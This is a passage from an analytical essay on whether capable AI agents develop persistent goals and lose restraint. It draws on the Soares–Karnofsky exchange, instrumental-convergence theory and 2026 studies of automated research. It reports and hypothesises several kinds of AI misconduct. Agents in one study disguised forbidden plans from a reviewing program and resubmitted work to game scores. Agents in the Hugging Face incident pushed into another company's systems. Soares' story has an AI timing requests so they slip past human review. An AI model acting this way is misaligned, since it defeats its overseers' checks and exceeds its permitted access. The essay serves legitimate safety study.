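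The first researcher could not refute this, but later argued that how far a habit carries over depends on how a system stores what it knows. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given only her name. Such a model could more easily plan a trick on him than on her. The second researcher replied that the habit of searching for missing knowledge is general, even when some facts are hard to retrieve.

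The argument about new obstacles gives good reason to think that a capable research AI could work out how to get the GPUs, but weaker reason to think that it would try. Human researchers who run short of computing power can also think of breaking into a server, but few of them do it. The second researcher accepts that training can instil tendencies other than goals, but expects the drive to solve the problem to override them often. How often is unclear, and probably depends on whether training ever rewarded breaking in.

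### Subgoals that leave room for one another

A system working on a long task spends most of its time on subgoals, so its persistence is largely in pursuing them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a subgoal differs in kind from a final goal, because it has to leave room for the system's other subgoals.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 to spend, the rent is 600, and flour is 10 a bag. If flour is only a subgoal of baking, the model will buy at most 40 bags and keep the rent money. If flour is its final goal, it will buy 100 bags and let the landlord evict the shop. A model that pursues flour as a subgoal also won't sacrifice the shop's ovens, staff or reputation with the bank to get it, since other subgoals depend on them, and it should stop buying flour once it has enough.

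This makes persistence on long tasks less alarming than Soares's wording suggests, because a planner that damaged everything else to reach each subgoal would rarely finish a long task. In the earlier three-block puzzle, a planner that put A on B without considering the rest of the tower had to undo its own work.

But the limits protect only what the system's other subgoals need. If the bakery never needs the mill's goodwill, its plan gives it no reason not to break into the mill's computer. Training can also lead a system to pursue a subgoal even when the subgoal no longer serves its purpose. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. A much more capable system that treated money the same way would have no reason to stop once it had enough.

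### Do most goals call for power?

When Soares warns about shutdown, he treats survival as a convergent instrumental subgoal. Some writers think this convergence is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on how an AI thinks. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in 2023 that if we picked a plan at random from those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

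Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, replies that Bensinger's argument is a different idea. Instrumental convergence is about what most goals would lead an AI to do, whereas Bensinger's argument is about what most successful plans involve. Turner thinks neither can predict behaviour without an assumption about how the AI chooses among plans. The world determines which plans are available and how likely each is to work, but which one the AI picks also depends on the AI itself.

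Suppose 95 per cent of the plans that would achieve some goal are dangerous. A system that considers plans in random order and takes the first one that would succeed will choose a dangerous plan 95 per cent of the time. A system that also rejects dangerous plans will find a safe one after considering about 20 successful plans on average. Even if nearly all successful plans are dangerous, we can't infer from this which system developers will build.

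A safe plan may be less likely to work than a dangerous one. If the best dangerous plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the best safe one 80 per cent, insisting on safety lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. If the tax is zero, any danger comes only from how the AI chooses. If no safe plan exists, the danger comes from attempting the task at all. Between these extremes, the danger depends on both which plans are available and how the AI chooses among them.

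Turner leaves open the weaker claim that training hard for success tends to produce systems that choose dangerous plans. This version matters most for reward training. A reward that depends only on the result favours the dangerous plan in this example by 0.9 to 0.8, as long as nobody penalises the danger and training includes such choices.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could expect a rational, superintelligent agent to do if we knew nothing about its goals, and so treats its desires as randomly chosen. If the agent has only two possible actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. When it has more options, Gallow finds that it tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and choose actions that allow more choices later.

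The last of these is easiest to see in a game. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

Gallow stresses that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it lives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that has random desires and sticks to its plans is more likely to play.

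He finds no general tendency for agents to gather resources or improve their own thinking. Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles between outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Under some idealised assumptions, surviving, gaining information and acquiring all-purpose resources extend the range in one of these ways.

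But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses two positions like these, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

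| What the agent values | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome at 1, three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, we can't say which position it would consider more powerful.

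Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would let it reach almost any goal, and less about an agent in a world where many others have power and seeking more is risky. Gallow and Tarsney reach somewhat different conclusions partly because they ask different questions. Gallow mainly tests whether convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome, while Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument that it does and says he is unsure about the rest.

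Neither result shows whether practice at long tasks produces lasting goals. Both philosophers assume that the agent already has desires that guide its choices, and they treat those desires as random because they assume we don't know what the desires are. The first assumption may not fit a model that takes its target from each instruction, and the second leaves out whatever the model's developers know about its training.

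### Measuring effort and consistency

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities towards a goal they are given. The paper points out that many earlier approaches equated goal-directedness with success at the task, which confuses a model that lacks an ability with one that has it but doesn't fully use it.

Suppose the shop model has to find the cheapest of ten suppliers, and separate tests show that it can look up and compare prices. If it checks three suppliers and stops, it isn't using all of its ability. If prices are spread evenly at random from 0 to 100, the average price is 50 for a supplier picked at random, 25 for the cheapest of three, and about 9 for the cheapest of ten. By checking only three, the model gets 61 per cent of the possible average saving over a random choice.

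The paper finds that most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. This fits Soares's description of models in 2023 as weak at long tasks and not very persistent. The paper doesn't test his claim that skill at long tasks and persistence improve together. The models it tested are also now well over a year old. Because the experimenters gave the models their goals, the paper can't show whether a model would keep a goal after someone withdrew it.

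The paper suggests that developers could train models to score higher on such a measure if they wanted more autonomous agents, or use it to monitor risk. It also notes that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, because they rule out some ways of reaching a goal. The shop model that won't break into the mill's computer is less goal-directed in this sense, and its owner should want that restraint.

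*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at how models fail. It divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The share that comes from variance is the model's incoherence. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should mainly show bias. Suppose the shop should end each run with 100 bags of flour. All four of these records have the same average squared error, 100:

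| Bags at the end of a run | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 86 half the time, 98 otherwise | 64 | 36 | 36% |
| 90 half the time, 110 otherwise | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 in 99 runs out of 100, none in the other | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The paper finds that models' failures become more incoherent the longer they spend reasoning and acting. In an artificial test environment, variance also came to dominate the error as models grew larger. These findings support the "hot mess" theory that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, with actions that fit any single goal less well. They count against the idea that longer work by itself brings out a steady, mistaken goal, and suggest that many failures will look more like industrial accidents than the deliberate pursuit of such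 a goal.

However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes much better at reaching its target. If better training cuts squared bias from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 15, the model is more consistent and its total error falls to a quarter of what it was, but incoherence rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

The last row of the table shows another limit, because an empty store in one run out of 100 counts as almost pure variance whether the model made a random mistake or deliberately sold all the flour to pursue something else. A goal that appears only in rare circumstances could therefore do great damage while the model's record still looks incoherent. Researchers need other evidence to tell these cases apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a promising approach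 by examining agents' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example so far from 2026 of agents persisting through many obstacles. Soares can point out how many of the agents looked for a way round each obstacle. Christiano can point out that the target came from the test, and Kokotajlo can point out that a target from outside was enough to lead the agents into another company's systems. To learn whether the target had become the agents' own, someone would have had to give them different instructions partway through and see whether they kept trying to pass the test.

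## Does original research require a model to reconsider its aims?

A research project can lose its target partway through, unlike a security test, whose target stays the same. An experiment may show that what the researchers hoped to prove is false, or it may answer their question without making clear what to ask next. In late 2022, Nate Soares told Holden Karnofsky that he expects an AI able to get past these moments to have picked up habits that make it dangerous, long before it reliably avoids plainly bad actions. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did. He published his account of the exchange, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, in 2023, after Soares had reviewed it in full.

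They agreed that an AI would be dangerous if it were able to overpower humanity, pursued convergent instrumental subgoals such as keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown, and did not reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions". Reliably avoiding such actions, or "restraint" for short, is a modest requirement that an AI could meet without sharing human values in any detail. But Karnofsky couldn't write it down as a rule, because making a poisonous chemical may be fine in one project and a crime in another.

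They also agreed that training would probably go wrong if developers rewarded mainly results and pushed models towards creative feats beyond human ability. Such training would strengthen the pursuit of those subgoals, while teaching models to avoid only the bad actions that an overseer can see and punish. They disagreed about whether gentler training would do better.

### A model that imitates Alice

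Karnofsky picked an example he thought was about as safe as such training could be. Developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to predict text until it can do the work of a top alignment researcher. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one such researcher, Alice, would, without rewarding it for outdoing her. Alice pursues some convergent subgoals herself, but she has plenty of restraint, so both men agreed that a fully faithful copy of her should be safe.

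Soares doubts that the copy would be faithful in the way that matters. He and Karnofsky pictured the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers, each of which gains influence when it helps predict Alice. Early in training, the useful patterns are shallow, such as that her favourite colour is blue, or that she starts on another neuron when she finishes examining one. After a while, these patterns stop improving the predictions.

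Now suppose Alice has worked out what every neuron in the network does, and has to decide how they fit together. Her plan may include a step for thinking of new insights, but it can't specify which ones. Even if she notices that she is stuck, she still has to decide what to do instead. Soares thinks the model can go one of two ways here.

The model may have learned patterns such as asking what one is trying to do and why, looking for obstacles and removing them, and building up general knowledge before choosing a direction. Alice does these things when she is stuck, so learning them helps the model predict her. The model can learn these patterns from people in many situations, and they work for almost any goal. Soares adds that developers couldn't just switch them off afterwards, because the model would need them to make any progress beyond its training.

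A model that lacks these patterns would work without direction. It might decode the first neuron again, pick a neuron in some other network, or write at length about what Alice has done so far. Each step would look like something Alice might do, but the project would make no progress. In Soares's view, this model is harmless only because it is useless for original research.

### Asking why one wanted it

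John Wentworth, commenting on the exchange, gave the example of spending several weeks trying to show that a certain probability distribution must take a specific form, then becoming convinced that it doesn't. At that point a researcher has to ask what the result was meant to achieve and how else to achieve it. Wentworth asks the same questions within minutes when a promising path turns out to be a dead end, and over months or years when a whole approach fails. People need to do this only when they don't have a correct plan from the start.

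Asking why it wants a goal is harmless for most goals, because the answer is a larger goal that the researcher already had. It becomes risky when the goal is close to the researcher's ultimate aims. Wentworth imagines an AI whose task is to work out corrigibility, which roughly means making AI systems accept correction and shutdown. The AI discovers that corrigibility as people first defined it is impossible, so it asks why it wanted corrigibility and looks for another way to achieve that purpose. If training gave the AI only a rough substitute for the goal its developers had in mind, it will tend to find loopholes where the substitute differs from that goal. For example, an AI that really wanted reviewers to approve its results might conclude that it only needs to write a convincing paper about corrigibility.

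Soares thinks it is hard to separate refocusing one's research from revising one's larger goals. People who keep asking why they do something sometimes decide that they never cared about it, only about something else. He means that the AI would develop new concepts and ways of thinking, as people often do in research, not that it would rewrite its own code. He also points out that societies that produce a lot of radically new thinking usually go through large cultural changes.

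One commenter objected that few top scientists are crazy, and that they don't seem to have examined themselves unusually closely. Scientists often drop hypotheses while keeping their morals, which counts against a tight link between revising the two in people. This is weaker evidence about a model that learned its morals by predicting what people write.

### What practice corrects

Reconsidering its aims would not make a model dangerous if its restraint held up equally well. Soares gives several reasons why it wouldn't.

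One argument is that training teaches a model how people pursue goals more reliably than why they show restraint. Human writing is full of people removing obstacles and gaining knowledge, and a model that misses these patterns will predict Alice's research badly and be corrected. Alice also doesn't murder a colleague to get more money for her research, even when she could get away with it. A model can predict this by assuming either that she is kind or that she is ruthless and knows murder would be a poor way to reach her goals. Both assumptions give the same prediction in ordinary situations, so training doesn't favor the assumption that she is kind.

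Soares's other main reason concerns situations after training that are unlike any the model has seen, where both sets of habits will be somewhat wrong. If the model has a faulty way of gaining options, it ends up with fewer of them, detects this and changes its method. But a faulty idea of which acts are out of bounds doesn't make its work go wrong, and may even help, because restraint rules out some effective ways of reaching a goal.

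In the earlier 100-step task, repairing most errors made the difference between usually failing and usually succeeding. If Soares is right, those repairs apply to the model's problem-solving but not to its restraint.

So a lot depends on whether anything could repair restraint. Another commenter suggested having the model regularly summarise its plans and ask a language model whether most people, or experts in the subject, would call them obviously dangerous. That would be a real source of correction, drawing on what the language model has read about right and wrong.

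Soares's essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) gives a reason to think such checks would have gaps. Soares imagines an AI that developers have trained to drop any deceptive thought. The AI notices delays when it sends long instructions to a laboratory. The delays happen because people review the instructions, but the AI can't think about avoiding review, so it turns the problem into an abstract graph, as it has done with strategy games, and solves it there. The solution is to send about a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. Each mental habit the AI used is useful and harmless alone, and training never had a chance to penalise the combination. Soares admits that the story's details are implausible. But a summary of the finished plan would be little more than a timetable, and a checker who didn't know the reason for it would probably approve it.

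### How much reflection does good research take?

One of Karnofsky's two main doubts was that a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a model to avoid plainly bad acts. Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment gives him some support, because a little variety in training helped a great deal. But those researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, whereas Soares worries about situations so unfamiliar that nobody would think to include them in training.

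Karnofsky also thinks that research might require much less reflection than Soares supposes. In his view, a model could be dumb in many ways, hardly ever reconsider its aims, and still do alignment research of any quality. Such a model would never reach the strange situations in which restraint might fail. He thinks this may be the more important disagreement. If he accepted Soares's view of research, he would also find it much less plausible that restraint would hold.

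Wentworth expected Karnofsky's imagined training to end badly, but he put less weight on this argument than Soares does. Soares thinks intellectual progress is limited by how well people notice that their picture of a problem is wrong and let go of it. Wentworth thinks the slow part, at least for fairly competent researchers, is finding useful and correct pieces of a new picture among exponentially many possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts is relatively quick after that. If he is right, a research AI would spend most of its effort on ideas and only occasionally ask why it wanted something, though that question would be no less risky when it came up.

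A later reviewer of the exchange thought that Karnofsky was relying on the imitation being inaccurate, since a very accurate copy of a person would, like the person, take drastic action in some extreme situations. The reviewer wasn't sure that a copy could be accurate enough to be useful and still be safe, but concluded that neither side had a decisive case.

Karnofsky puts Soares's confidence in his view at about 85 per cent. Karnofsky thinks someone who studied the question far more closely than he had might reasonably become about 70 per cent confident of it, but he gives no figure for himself. Soares is more than 85 per cent confident that AI will end in disaster, he says, because he sees many separate ways for it to happen. If there were five independent ways, each with a 50 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 97 per cent.

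His confidence in this claim comes from a kind of game he has played against himself. An attacker proposes a way the model could go wrong after training, and a defender describes something in the training data that would have corrected that mistake. The attacker then looks for a subtler one. The attacker wins if the defender has to invent unlikely training data, and loses if the attack has to assume that the model learned unnatural concepts or if the failure comes only after the model has done something decisive for humanity.

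Soares and Karnofsky each think they would win the game. Soares admits that the players would be making everything up and would find it hard to agree on whose claims were harder to believe. One reader played both sides and moved slightly towards Karnofsky's view, but thought a better attacker might have won. The game is a good way to make an intuition specific, but it provides little evidence for someone who doesn't already share it.

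### The test they proposed

Karnofsky therefore suggested that Soares should change his mind if AI systems did really useful alignment research after training broadly like that of early 2023, and humanity was still here. At least some of those systems would also have to seem silly in important ways, or show little sign of reflecting or of reconciling conflicting goals.

He set the standard by listing papers and essays he considered serious attempts at the problem, including work by the research group Redwood on how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. An AI would have to be the main contributor to something about as impressive as work at around the 20th percentile of the list. The work would also have to show that the AI was engaging with the problem, and not just benefiting from a weird trick.

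Soares agreed that clear signals of roughly this kind could exist. He was less optimistic about getting one, because he considers a lot of well-regarded alignment work obviously hopeless.

### Research with a score

The most impressive automated alignment work so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as flattering the user, inventing facts and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways of retraining the model, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results.

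For each fault, the agents had three to five tests to improve. The score on a test was

$$\frac{\text{new result} - \text{original result}}{\text{perfect result} - \text{original result}},$$

so a model that went from 60 to 80 per cent scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which punishes uneven progress. Scores of 0.5 and 0.08 average 0.29 in the ordinary way, but their geometric mean is only 0.2.

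For each fault, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

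Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random noise that had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

More important for Soares's argument, these agents never had to decide what the project was for. People had chosen the faults and the tests, and the agents received a score after every attempt that showed whether they were getting closer. They switched when one training method stopped working as well as another, but always to improve the same score. They also stayed close to the literature. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used one approach, in which the model learns from its own non-flattering answers.

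By one measure, they weren't short of new ideas. An AI judge gave the winning method for flattery 39 for novelty and the human ideas 36. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the winner scored 64 for novelty. This new winner did worse than the less novel method in open-ended conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, although the same experiment on power seeking gave a much better result. This kind of novelty means finding a new way to reach a fixed aim, which is different from seeing that the aim was wrong.

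Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the eight reached the top three. They were doing narrow research with a fixed aim, so a model can lose restraint without reconsidering its goals.

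### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came much closer to the moment Soares described. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for data in tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

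| | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' overall grade, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Share of the $3,000 that the agent used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Works cited by the agent | 16 | 36 |
| Works cited in the authors' own paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors found their early hypotheses reasonable. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and never tried a fundamentally different one. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

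The agents also had plenty of warning, since they could ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents often backtracked within an experiment but never on the project as a whole. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

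This closely resembles the ambling that Soares predicted. Each revision was one a careful researcher might make, but together they made no progress. The detector agent changed its aim from building a detector to showing that nobody could build one, but nothing suggests that it considered what the detector had been for. The agents were also honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the results didn't support.

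There are other explanations, and the paper's many contributors disagree about which is right. The agents may have lacked creativity, or misjudged how much evidence they needed. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result. The researchers who led the study point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

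### What the companies measure

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people currently decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it.

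Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next level, an AI would find the problem, decide what work was needed and do it alone. Anthropic found that none of the areas of its work it measured were at that level.

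IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the 26% figure is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from Anthropic's internal records. Claude researched how people and AI had done each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The rise from February is so large that rating errors are unlikely to explain all of it, but the exact share is uncertain. Most of a company's research and development may also be tasks that don't require anyone to rethink the project.

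An earlier Anthropic essay, *When AI builds itself*, includes a measure closer to the Alice example. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. The best model's step was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, which shows progress at continuing research already under way. But according to the summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach is a dead end.

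### What each side can claim

None of this is yet the research that Soares had in mind. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to guide them. At the companies, humans mostly decide what to do when a project needs a new direction. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves, and failed. The mathematical results of 2026 are more original, but with a famous conjecture, everyone knows in advance what to prove or disprove.

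Karnofsky can fairly claim that models which show little reflection already do useful alignment work, faster and more cheaply than many people expected. The models of 2026 have also had far more reinforcement learning than he assumed, and he and Soares both thought heavy training on results would make matters worse. But they had agreed from the start that they were discussing research with new insights, not just helpful tools. Retraining methods selected by test scores don't clearly meet that standard, and the people who built the tests deserve much of the credit for them.

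The hardest part of research for current models seems close to where Soares said it would be, but there isn't yet much evidence for the more worrying half of his argument. To test whether restraint falls behind, researchers need models that do abandon a failing project and find a better one, so they can check whether those models break more rules than models that don't. A model could also learn to restart failed projects as a research skill without ever questioning its top goal in the same way, which would support Karnofsky's view.

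Karnofsky also said he should move towards Soares's view if AI were often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, while nothing like the alignment papers on his list had appeared. In mathematics, AI may already be close to meeting the first part of that condition. If AI systems go on to make discoveries in many other sciences but still need people to tell them which alignment questions to ask, he would have reason to think Soares was right about what such research takes.
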